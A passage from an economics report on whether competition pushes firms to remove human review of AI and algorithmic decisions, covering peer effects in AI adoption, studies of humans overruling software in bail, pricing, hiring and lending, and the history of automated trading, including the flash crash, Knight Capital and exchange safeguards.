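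The lack of response to foreign firms is consistent with a competitive motive, since a Portuguese builder rarely loses work to a German one. Baumann and colleagues point out that it is also consistent with firms learning from each other, because a domestic firm faces similar customers, laws and working practices, which makes it a better guide to whether AI would be profitable.

A stronger test would first give every firm convincing evidence of how well the technology works, then tell half of them how many rivals had adopted it. Firms would learn little more about the technology from the number of adopters, so any effect of telling them would come mostly from competition or a wish to conform. Menkhoff's trial used both kinds of information but gave them to separate groups.

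### How far one adoption could spread

If firms respond to one another, an initial increase in adoption could lead to further rounds. Suppose a subsidy directly persuades 10 more Italian firms in every hundred to buy robots. With a slope of 0.704, about 7 more would follow, then about 5 more in response to those, and so on. The total increase would be 10 / (1 − 0.704), or about 34 firms in every hundred, which is a multiplier of about 3.4.

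This multiplier depends on strong assumptions. All firms would have to carry out their plans and respond like those whose expectations changed in the experiment. They would also have to notice each new adoption, which is doubtful given how badly they underestimated their rivals' adoption. If managers noticed only half of each increase, the multiplier would fall to about 1.5. Another problem is that managers estimated how many rivals would use robots or AI, but the response concerned robots alone. A rival that already used AI and then bought a robot would not change the share they had estimated.

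Even if all the assumptions held, the multiplier would be very uncertain. It would be about 2 if the slope were one standard error lower, and more than 10 if it were one standard error higher. At a slope of 1 or higher, the rounds would never shrink, so the formula would no longer work.

The same calculation doesn't work for the EU slope of 0.570, because that slope links the share of firms investing in AI to the share of one firm's investment that goes to AI. If a firm raises its AI spending from 8% to 10% of investment, the number of firms investing in AI stays the same, so there is no second round to calculate. The slope for whether a firm invests in AI at all has matching units, but its range includes zero.

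### From plans to decisions

The Italian and EU results need a follow-up because managers may abandon a plan when costs rise or a bank refuses a loan. *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the registration for the Italian trial, includes a follow-up survey of some of the same firms about their AI adoption a year later, but the February 2026 revision of the paper still reports only the firms' plans. *Innovation Across Borders*, the registration for the EU trial, mentions a possible follow-up survey and linking the data to company accounts, but the researchers did not yet know whether either would be feasible.

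Even data on actual purchases would not show who makes the decisions, since Alder could double its AI budget and keep every officer. In the EU survey, only 9% of firms reported significant use of AI, so most had probably handed very few decisions to it. The experiments suggest that rivals influence investment, but they do not show whether rivals influence the decision to remove human approval.

Researchers could test this by telling lenders what share of their rivals let software approve loans without an officer, then checking a year later who approves the lenders' own loans. Managers in both surveys underestimated how many rivals had adopted the technology, so accurate information generally encouraged them to invest more. The effect here might be the opposite, because managers may overestimate how much authority rivals have given to AI. Companies have more reason to advertise their software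 than the officers who still sign its decisions. If so, accurate figures would make Alder less inclined to remove its own officers.

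## Experiments comparing AI alone with AI under human review

Figures about rivals might change Alder's plans, but they would not show what Alder would gain by removing its loan officers. If the officers improve on the software's decisions, a lender that keeps them may have little to fear from Birch. Researchers have compared AI alone with AI under human review in laboratory experiments and in a smaller number of working businesses and courts.

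### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people who worked with generative AI. They expressed every result as *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, by an average *g* of 0.53. Experimenters had also tested the AI by itself for only 171 of the results. In those, people with AI did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, with an average *g* of −0.35.

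Suppose loan officers average 70 points on a test of lending decisions, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.53 would mean that officers with AI average 75.3. If the AI alone averages 78.8, officers with AI score 3.5 points lower than it does, a *g* of −0.35. Alder would improve its decisions by giving its officers AI, and would improve them more by letting the AI decide alone.

Matching the better of the person and the AI is a strict standard, because a combination can beat the person by a wide margin and still fall short of the AI. Researchers also pick the winner after seeing the scores, whereas Alder would have to choose beforehand. Picking the higher score slightly overstates the winner's performance, because which score is higher depends partly on luck. The average of −0.35 also includes tasks on which the person did better than the AI, and removing the person from those tasks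 would make the results worse.

An earlier analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found that human-AI combinations performed worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) breaks this result down by which was stronger. The combination beat the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The paper also describes a trial in which doctors had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% with the AI model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

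Dividing a task between the person and the AI may also help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better on both comparisons when each handled different parts of the task. At Alder, for example, the software might read the bank statements while an officer telephones the employer, with neither redoing the other's work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because they looked for several such patterns without correcting for the number of tests, and because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

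The overall shortfall is fairly well supported. It comes from 54 experiments, and leaving out the eight most unusual ones only shrinks it to 0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some entries may be wrong. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

### Judges and hiring managers who overrule a score

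In one large American city, software gives bail judges a risk score for each defendant and recommends release or detention before trial, but the judge can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the effect of those overrides. The main difficulty was that nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a new crime if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore compare outcomes across judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

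They then compared each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those miss court or face a new arrest. If that figure would have been only 16% had the software released the 80% it considered safest, her overrides raised it by two percentage points. Without a fixed release rate, a judge more lenient than the software would look worse even if she ranked defendants by risk equally well.

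On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The 10% who beat the software resembled the rest in age, politics and experience, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

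According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, randomly assigned by whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. Seeing it did not noticeably improve the judge's decisions. Following it automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made alone, mainly because more people who would not have gone on to commit a crime would have faced cash bail. Llama 3, an openly available language model, made the same kind of mistake when given the same information.

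The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not hold fixed the share of defendants facing cash bail, so the tool's harsher cut-off counts against it in their comparison, as do any mistakes in ranking people by risk. A county could relax the cut-off without giving the decision back to a judge. The answer also depends on values, because the judge is clearly preferable only if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime.

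Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, and found a pattern like the one among bail judges. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the managers chose how often to overrule the test, and those who did so frequently may have differed in other ways.

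### Switching overrides off at random

A firm can learn more by blocking some of its employees' overrides at random. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, the European online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. Zalando's software sets a discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialize in a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a deeper discount, but they must set the same discount in every country.

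The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of managers' price changes that Zalando's forecasts rated lowest. The second covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and included every change. The table shows what happened when Zalando blocked the price cuts managers had wanted to make.

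| Effect of blocking managers' changes | First experiment (lowest-rated changes) | Second experiment (all changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 30% higher | About 14% higher |
| Sales | 65% lower | 39% lower |
| Revenue | 60% lower | 38% lower |
| Profit | 237% higher | No clear change |

The profit figure in the first experiment is so large partly because the products had been earning little. At the managers' prices, one half of the products lost money overall. The second experiment found no clear change overall, but blocking the better-rated half of the overrides reduced profit. Blocking the worse-rated half seemed to raise it, though chance could explain the increase. Two weeks may also be too short to show the cost of unsold stock, which managers sometimes cut prices to clear.

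Huelden and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to block the worst overrides and let the rest through. That would probably earn more than blocking or accepting all of them, but it would take final control away from managers, who could overrule the pricing software only when another program allowed it.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes a year-long trial at an American car-parts retailer. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested software that selected underperforming parts for removal from stores. The company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. The researchers let those rejections stand in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the others. Stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable than stores that followed the software. For new products, however, the buyers' rejections raised profitability by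 more than 23%.

The software had no sales history for new parts, but the buyers talked regularly to people who worked for the original manufacturers. Manufacturers see demand for a new part before independent shops do, because owners get replacement parts from dealers while their cars are under warranty, and the dealers order from the manufacturer. New parts made up only a small share of the range, so the buyers' good overrides on them could not make up for the bad ones on older parts.

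### Lenders and a bank that use people to make the final decision

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese small-business lender that has tried three of Alder's options. Loan officers decided every application until 2020, and from 2021 the software decided alone. In mid-2023 the company hired new officers, who could see the software's recommendations, to make the final decisions. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and the software rejected so many applicants that the business struggled to grow.

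Each officer now spends about half an hour talking to an applicant and the employee who handled the application. The software had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned less than the software's recommendations would have, by an average of about 0.5% of the money lent, although the officers did better in 52% of cases. Officers did better relative to the software when they used information that it lacked, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower, when the case was complicated, and in the half-hour before dinner.

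These are correlations from one company. The data also cover only approved loans, so they miss any benefit from human reviewers refusing bad applicants whom the software would have accepted. Still, the case shows that a firm can reverse full automation. The company brought people back because it wanted to lend more, and it kept them even though they did not clearly improve the profit on each loan.

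Human judgment may be more useful when the software has little data. Chen and colleagues summarize a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta on trade credit, which lets customers pay suppliers later. Half the lenders received more freedom to depart from the software's recommendations. Their credit risk fell more than the other lenders' did, especially for private clients without social media accounts, on whom the software may have had less data.

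A reviewer also needs to recognize which recommendations are likely to be wrong. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu describes a field experiment that let some loan reviewers see the main factors behind the software's recommendation. These reviewers were better at choosing when to overrule the software, usually doing so when the factors seemed to contradict one another, though they did not overrule it much more often than other reviewers. This reduced wrongful refusals without greatly increasing bad loans. Reviewers who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

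Human review may be worth keeping even if it doesn't improve the decisions. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* reports a field experiment in which customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice either from AI alone or from AI and a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice, and customers followed it more closely, especially when the investments were risky. This left them financially better off. They followed the advice more closely because the banker's involvement made it more appealing, not because they expected her to make it more accurate.

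That appeal might remain even if the banker approved everything without reading it. Her role would then be the kind of ceremonial human control that Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts.

### More accurate AI and less careful reviewers

The quality of human review can depend on the quality of the AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. He built the applications from data on real people who had taken a mathematics test, so he knew which candidates were good enough. Some recruiters worked with AI that was right about 85% of the time and others with AI that was right about 75%, and all knew how accurate theirs was.

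Recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application, followed its advice less often, and were more accurate than recruiters with the better AI. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account, but not when Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong answers. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI. A bonus of up to $20 for accuracy gave the recruiters some reason to stay alert, but they still had a weak incentive to do so, because vigilance takes effort and rarely changes the outcome when AI is usually right.

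Another group of recruiters had AI that was always right. They were the most accurate group, but they sometimes overruled the AI and were wrong every time. More experienced recruiters did particularly badly with this AI because they were more willing to rely on their own judgment, a habit that helped them when the AI was weaker.

Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better results from people and AI together by choosing less accurate AI. That makes sense only for a firm committed to keeping its recruiters, since a rival could let the best available AI decide alone.

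### Limiting people to the cases where they help

People helped most in these studies when they knew something relevant that the software did not, such as a manufacturer's orders or a defendant's mental illness. Human review was also promising for new products and little-known borrowers, because the software had few records to learn from. Contradictory signals could alert a reviewer to an unusual case. Long experience was a poor predictor of good judgment, at least among the bail judges.

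A firm could therefore limit overrides rather than keep or abolish them all. Suppose that new parts bring in 5% of the car-parts retailer's profit when it always follows the software. Letting buyers overrule the software only on new parts would then raise total profit by about 1.2%. Letting them overrule it on everything reduces profit by 5.77%. A rival that abolished overrides would do better than the retailer does now, but worse than the retailer would if it allowed them only on new parts.

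A court could similarly restrict overrides to its best judges, but identifying them would require years of records and a way to estimate what detained defendants would have done. Restricting overrides by type of case is easier, but the types have to be updated, because a new part eventually acquires a sales history and the buyer's advantage disappears.

These results suggest that if competition pushes firms towards whatever works best, people would keep authority over a small share of decisions. That share is smaller than many organizations now give them, but larger than the strongest versions of the selection argument imply. This conclusion also assumes that software does not learn to handle the remaining cases.

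### How quickly the comparison can change

AI is improving fast enough to make a comparison out of date within a year. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each succeeded on about 21%.

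In October 2025, a client who accepted an agent's work without checking it would have received professional-quality work in about one of every 40 projects. Thirteen months later, the rate was about two in five with the best model and one in five with the others. Tasks can therefore move quickly out of the group where a person is clearly stronger than the AI, which is the group where adding a person had helped in the 2024 meta-analysis. The figures do not justify ending checks, because most projects still needed someone to reject or repair the work.

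Published experiments lag behind this pace. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of its results probably come from models that firms have since replaced. However, their two analyses cover different generations of AI and almost entirely different experiments, and in both, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The difficulty of combining people with AI therefore does not seem limited to one generation of models.

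### Costs and benefits that short trials miss

Short trials can easily miss rare disasters, such as the discrimination settlements in the earlier lending example. Researchers can still plant wrong answers to test how reviewers respond to serious errors. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. A hospital that relied on them to catch the AI's worst mistakes would be much less protected than their usual accuracy suggested.

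The radiologists repeated the supposed AI's errors, but a second opinion is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups of people and AI were more accurate than either alone because their mistakes tended to cancel out. Alder could keep some of this benefit by asking an officer to judge a file before seeing the software's recommendation, though this would take longer than checking a finished decision. A trial at Alder would also not show whether a wrongly refused applicant could borrow elsewhere, which is less likely when lenders use the same model.

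Accuracy and profit also do not measure whether people accept the decision as legitimate. The savings bank could measure part of this by tracking whether customers followed its advice. Defendants cannot refuse jail, so a court could improve its misconduct figures while losing public trust, and the bail comparisons would not measure that loss.

Other effects take years to appear. Reviewers may lose skill, as the disputed colonoscopy evidence suggests, but they may also help improve the software. A lender that relies entirely on software never finds out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. When the Chinese company's officers approve people whom the software would have refused, the company learns whether those people repay. It could use these repayment records to train better software, which might eventually make the officers less useful.

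## Financial trading, where machines displaced human traders

The record of automation in financial trading covers several decades, far longer than any experiment comparing people with AI. As recently as the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most transactions. According to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), electronic systems now handle almost all of them in most major markets. Much of this software follows simple fixed rules, and few people would call it AI today, but it has decision authority because it buys and sells without anyone's approval.

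### How a faster trader profits from an old price

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of the outstanding offers to buy or sell each stock. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $99.98 and the best offer to sell is $100.02. The 4-cent gap is the bid-ask spread, and an investor who wants the share immediately pays $100.02. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

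Trading firms called market makers offer to both buy and sell a share, and try to earn the spread, which is the difference between the two prices. Their main risk is that news will change the share's value before they can update their offers. If good news raises the value from $100 to $100.10, an offer to sell at $100.02 becomes a stale quote. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while other firms send messages to buy. If a buyer's message arrives first, the buyer gains 8 cents a share at the market maker's expense. The firms may all have seen the news at the same moment and understood it equally well, so only the order in which their messages arrive matters.

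Fast traders often react to a price change in another market. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The two prices move almost perfectly together over a minute, but their correlation over a thousandth of a second is only 0.007. When the Chicago price jumps, the New York price is briefly out of date, and a fast trader can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one. Budish and colleagues found an average of about 890 such opportunities a day between 2005 and 2011, worth roughly $75 million a year.

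Firms spent heavily to trade faster than their rivals. In 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds, which made the cable obsolete.

The typical price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from each gap hardly changed. Every jump in prices created a new chance to profit, so firms always had a reason to be faster than their rivals. This is unusual, because the profit from a method usually shrinks as rivals copy it.

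People were already too slow for these trades in 2005, since a blink takes about 400 milliseconds. The later race for speed was between machines, so it cannot explain why machines replaced human traders.

### Why market makers keep paying for speed

Budish and colleagues argue that this race is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in which Alder and Birch both automated and both earned less. (Biais and colleagues reached a related conclusion with their model of fast and slow institutions.)

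Suppose that investors trade a share four times a minute, 100 shares at a time, and that once a minute news moves its price by 10 cents. Fast equipment costs a firm $1 a minute. Let *h* be half the bid-ask spread, *J* the size of the price jump, *j* the number of jumps a minute and *f* the number of investors' trades a minute. When all jumps are the same size, the model gives

*h* = *J* × *j* / (*j* + *f*),

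which is 10 × 1/5, or 2 cents. Investors therefore pay market makers 4 × 100 × 2 cents, or $8 a minute.

With these numbers, eight firms buy fast equipment. One posts offers, and the other seven try to trade against those offers when they become stale. After each jump, all eight send messages at the same instant, and each has a one-in-eight chance of being first. The firm that posts offers loses $8 whenever another firm beats it, or $7 a minute on average. That leaves $1 of the investors' $8, which exactly covers its equipment. Each of the other seven wins $8 in one of every eight jumps on average, which also exactly covers its equipment. No firm makes a profit, and all the money investors pay is spent on fast equipment.

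If all eight firms gave up the equipment, each would still win one race in eight, investors would pay the same, and every firm would keep $1 a minute. But any one of them could then buy the equipment again, win every race, and take $8 a minute while spending $1. Cheaper equipment wouldn't reduce total spending, because at 50 cents a minute, 16 firms would buy it and together still spend $8. This fits the finding that profits per gap stayed the same while the gaps became much shorter.

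Investors now pay narrower spreads than they did when people ran the markets. Budish and colleagues credit cheaper computing in general, not the race for the last few milliseconds, and think spreads would be even narrower without the race. If they are right, replacing people with computers saved investors money, but the race then wasted part of the saving.

### A race a minute in London

Ordinary market data leave out the losers of these races because failed messages don't change the order book. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. Their data cover nine weeks in autumn 2015 and the shares of 350 large UK companies.

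They found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for each company in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winner's message had arrived after the loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put it first. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares.

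The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, and that eliminating them would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. The worldwide figure is an extrapolation from nine weeks of trading on one exchange more than a decade ago, so it is much less certain than the London results.

Six firms accounted for over 80% of both race wins and race losses. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the offers that race winners took, but took only about 20% themselves. This suggests that strong competition doesn't make every firm copy the leaders. When only the first message in a race earns anything, a firm that spends heavily to become seventh fastest gains very little. Slower firms can still do business by posting offers and charging a spread that covers their losses to faster ones.

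### The New York Stock Exchange tries to keep its people

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) is a useful test of whether human control is hard to keep, because its managers wanted to keep some. In *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) studied the exchange from 2003 to 2012 through visits and interviews.

In 2003 each stock had a specialist, a trader who collected orders from brokers on the floor and held auctions to set the price. Specialists also traded with their own firms' money when buyers or sellers were scarce. Specialists gave brokers vague hints about who else was interested, which helped large investors find each other without revealing their plans to everyone. They knew about orders before others did and could abuse that knowledge. Specialist firms agreed to pay $240 million after accusations that included trading ahead of customers, although a judge later reversed the convictions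 of leading specialists.

Electronic rivals had been appearing since 1996, and some later ones charged very low prices. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, adopted rules that would make the NYSE respond to incoming orders within a second, but a specialist's auction could take 30 seconds. In response, the exchange introduced Hybrid, a system in which computers matched orders of any size while specialists continued to hold auctions.

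Hybrid worked badly. By the time a specialist had found a buyer for a seller, a computer had often already traded with one of them. "The order walks away from you," one specialist complained. The new computers also took 360 milliseconds to process an order, while rivals took about ten.

| Year | NYSE's share of trading in the stocks it lists | Floor traders' share of NYSE volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 80% | 48% |
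| 2003 | 78% | 37% |
| 2005 | 76% | 29% |
| 2006 | 71% | 19% |
| 2007 | 44% | 11% (January to June) |
| 2009 | 27% | 22% |

Beunza and Millo conclude that the NYSE automated because the law required it, not because fast, cheap software had become available. That explains the timing of Hybrid. But the table shows that floor traders' share of volume had already fallen from 48% to 29% by 2005, before the one-second requirement took effect and when the exchange had lost few customers to automated rivals. Floor traders were losing work to the exchange's own computers, which already matched small orders.

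Most of the NYSE's loss of business came after it began to automate. Customers may have wanted a speed that no floor could provide, but Hybrid's slow computers and rivals' low prices could also have driven them away. The NYSE therefore comes close to the case described at the start, in which an organization tries to keep people in control and falls behind, but nobody can tell how much of the loss happened because it kept them.

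In 2008 the exchange tried again, keeping human auctions at the start and end of the day and when prices moved sharply, and leaving the rest to computers. Specialists received their own trading algorithms and gave up their early view of other people's orders. One specialist had turned his gut feeling into a rule that placed a buy order when a stock moved more than three dollars from its average price. The decline in the exchange's market share slowed, and the floor's share of volume rose to 22% in 2009. But that figure includes trades made by the specialists' new algorithms, so it doesn't show that people were making more of the decisions.

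### What happened when the trading floor closed

The COVID-19 pandemic later allowed researchers to measure what the remaining people on the trading floor contributed. The NYSE closed its floor on March 23, 2020, and began to reopen it on May 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). While the floor was closed, the exchange traded entirely by computer.

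Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared stocks that lost their floor traders with stocks that the closure did not affect. The panic of that month hit both groups, so it should not explain a difference between them. Spreads widened in the stocks that lost their floor traders, and pricing errors rose by 2–6%, according to the UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots*. According to an earlier summary of the research published by Interactive Brokers, the effects were strongest in the opening and closing auctions, where human traders still did most of their work.

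Roesch offers two explanations. People on a trading floor share information that electronic trading does not convey, and customers can give a broker some discretion over when and how to trade. The specialists' vague hints in 2003 served a similar purpose.

Markets Media reported that Nasdaq, which has no trading floor, had narrower spreads than the NYSE in large companies' shares both before and after the NYSE closed its floor. Near the end of the day, Nasdaq's advantage grew from 13% to 25% after the closure, as one would expect if the floor traders had been helping. Near the start of the day, it shrank from 48% to 38%. This comparison involves different companies in an unusually chaotic month, so Brogaard and colleagues' results are more reliable. But human traders can improve an exchange's prices without making them as good as a fully electronic rival's.

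The NYSE also did not lose significant market share during the closure, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, published that May. Two months may be too short for customers to leave, but the finding suggests that competition gave the exchange little reason to keep its floor traders, even though they were useful. They got investors slightly better prices, but few investors would notice the difference on any single trade. The floor was also part of the exchange's brand, which gave it another reason to reopen. By 2003, 55 international television networks were broadcasting from the floor.

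### The flash crash and a badly chosen instruction

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in what is now known as the flash crash. That afternoon, an investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's trader could have managed the sale personally or passed it to a broker, but used an algorithm instead. The algorithm was instructed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

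The instruction was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 9,000 in the next. But high-frequency firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them. If that doubled the volume, the algorithm would sell 18,000, even though there were no new buyers.

Regulators blamed this sale for setting off the crash. But in *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the US futures regulator, stressed that "there was no one culprit" and pointed out that bad news from Europe had already made traders nervous and buyers scarce. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted the official account altogether. The algorithm had no minimum price. The trader had handed over both the timing of each sale, which a machine may well manage better, and the decision whether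 to keep selling as the price collapsed. A minimum price would have left part of that second decision to a human.

Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled about 20,000 trades, including 12,306 on Nasdaq and 4,903 on Arca, the NYSE's electronic exchange, but none from the NYSE's floor. Beunza and Millo attribute this difference to people who saw that no news could justify the fall. Shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, for example, fell to $39 elsewhere but only to $56 at the NYSE.

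This suggests that keeping people available helps, but much of the evidence comes from the exchange's own officials and lawyer. The NYSE switched from automatic to manual trading whenever a price moved too far, and did so more than 70,000 times that day, compared with about 50 on a normal day. Traders could hardly have given each switch much thought, so the delay may have helped as much as their judgment. Sellers could also go to other exchanges while the NYSE slowed down, which may have made prices on those exchanges worse.

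### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had people watching its system when the system failed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that in late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. That server still contained an old function that, because of an earlier change, no longer stopped buying or selling once it had filled an order.

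When the market opened on August 1, the server began sending orders continuously. Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed the unwanted shares piling up at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collecting the shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

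Knight's staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail in the same way. The firm had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's staff were on the loop, meaning they could watch the system and in principle stop it, but they spent 45 minutes looking for the cause. Someone with an instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards could have saved most of the money without understanding the fault. A firm that relies on people to intervene therefore has to decide beforehand what they should do, because working it out during the failure is too expensive.

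### Limits, pauses and kill functions for everyone

People now control trading mostly by setting limits in advance and keeping the power to stop the system afterwards, rather than by deciding individual trades. Regulators require parts of this arrangement.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders when they exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. People choose the limits, but a computer has to enforce them because a person would react too slowly. A firm's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight, the first firm it punished under the rule, would pay a $12 million penalty. That was less than 3% of what the failure had cost Knight, so other firms probably had more reason to fear a similar loss than a fine.

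Checking an order takes time, so when millionths of a second decide who trades first, a firm could gain an advantage by skipping the check. A rule requiring every broker to check reduces this disadvantage for careful firms.

US regulators also introduced pauses in the trading of individual stocks after the flash crash. Under a system that the SEC approved in 2012, a stock cannot trade outside a price band around its recent average. If its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. This gives people time to look for news and withdraw mistaken orders. The pause applies on all exchanges, so sellers cannot move to one that is still open, as they could when only the NYSE slowed down. But Beunza and Millo warned that market-wide pauses might prevent the NYSE from switching to its own human auctions, so the pauses could also take work away from people.

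In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must have a kill function, which lets them cancel any or all of their outstanding orders immediately. Such a function would have given Knight's staff a suitable tool, though they would still have needed to know when to use it.

These safeguards can also cover newer kinds of AI, since a limit on orders works the same way whether a fixed rule or an AI agent produced them. Agents built on language models respond far too slowly for the fastest trading, so they are better suited to slower decisions, such as which shares a fund should hold for the next month. A person has time to review a monthly decision, so competition on speed alone does not force funds to drop that review.

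### Auctions that make speed less valuable

Budish and colleagues propose to end the race with frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short period without showing them to anyone, then trades them all at the single price where supply meets demand. The 2013 draft suggested an auction every second, while the published version (Budish, Cramton and Shim 2015) gives a tenth of a second as an example.

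A small advantage in speed would then seldom matter. A trader who learns news 3 milliseconds before everyone else gains only if the news arrives in the last 3 milliseconds before an auction closes. That happens 0.3% of the time with auctions every second and 3% of the time with auctions every tenth of a second.

An auction would also make fast traders who saw the same news compete on price. Suppose a share is now worth $100.10, but a slow market maker is still offering it at $100.02. On today's exchanges, the first buy order to arrive gets that price. In an auction, a trader who bid $100.02 would lose to one who bid $100.03, and the bidding would continue up to $100.10. The market maker would then receive the share's full value despite the outdated offer.

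Frequent batch auctions would make investors wait a moment for their trades, and a summary of a UK government report dismissed them as "unrealistic and draconian". The plan may be unrealistic, since it would change the basic design of stock exchanges, but "draconian" is harder to defend when the delay is one second or less. Budish and colleagues also expect the auctions to make trading software more reliable, because firms would have less reason to skip error checks to save time.

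Even one-second auctions would leave the decisions to machines, since nobody can review a trade that quickly. Bringing people back would require much longer intervals, such as the specialists' 30 seconds or the three auctions a day that some economists have proposed. A reform can therefore remove wasteful competition between machines without returning authority to people.

### Which other fields share these conditions

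Several features of trading made it hard to leave each decision to a person:

- **Speed can decide who wins.** A better judgment is worth nothing if another firm has already taken the offer.
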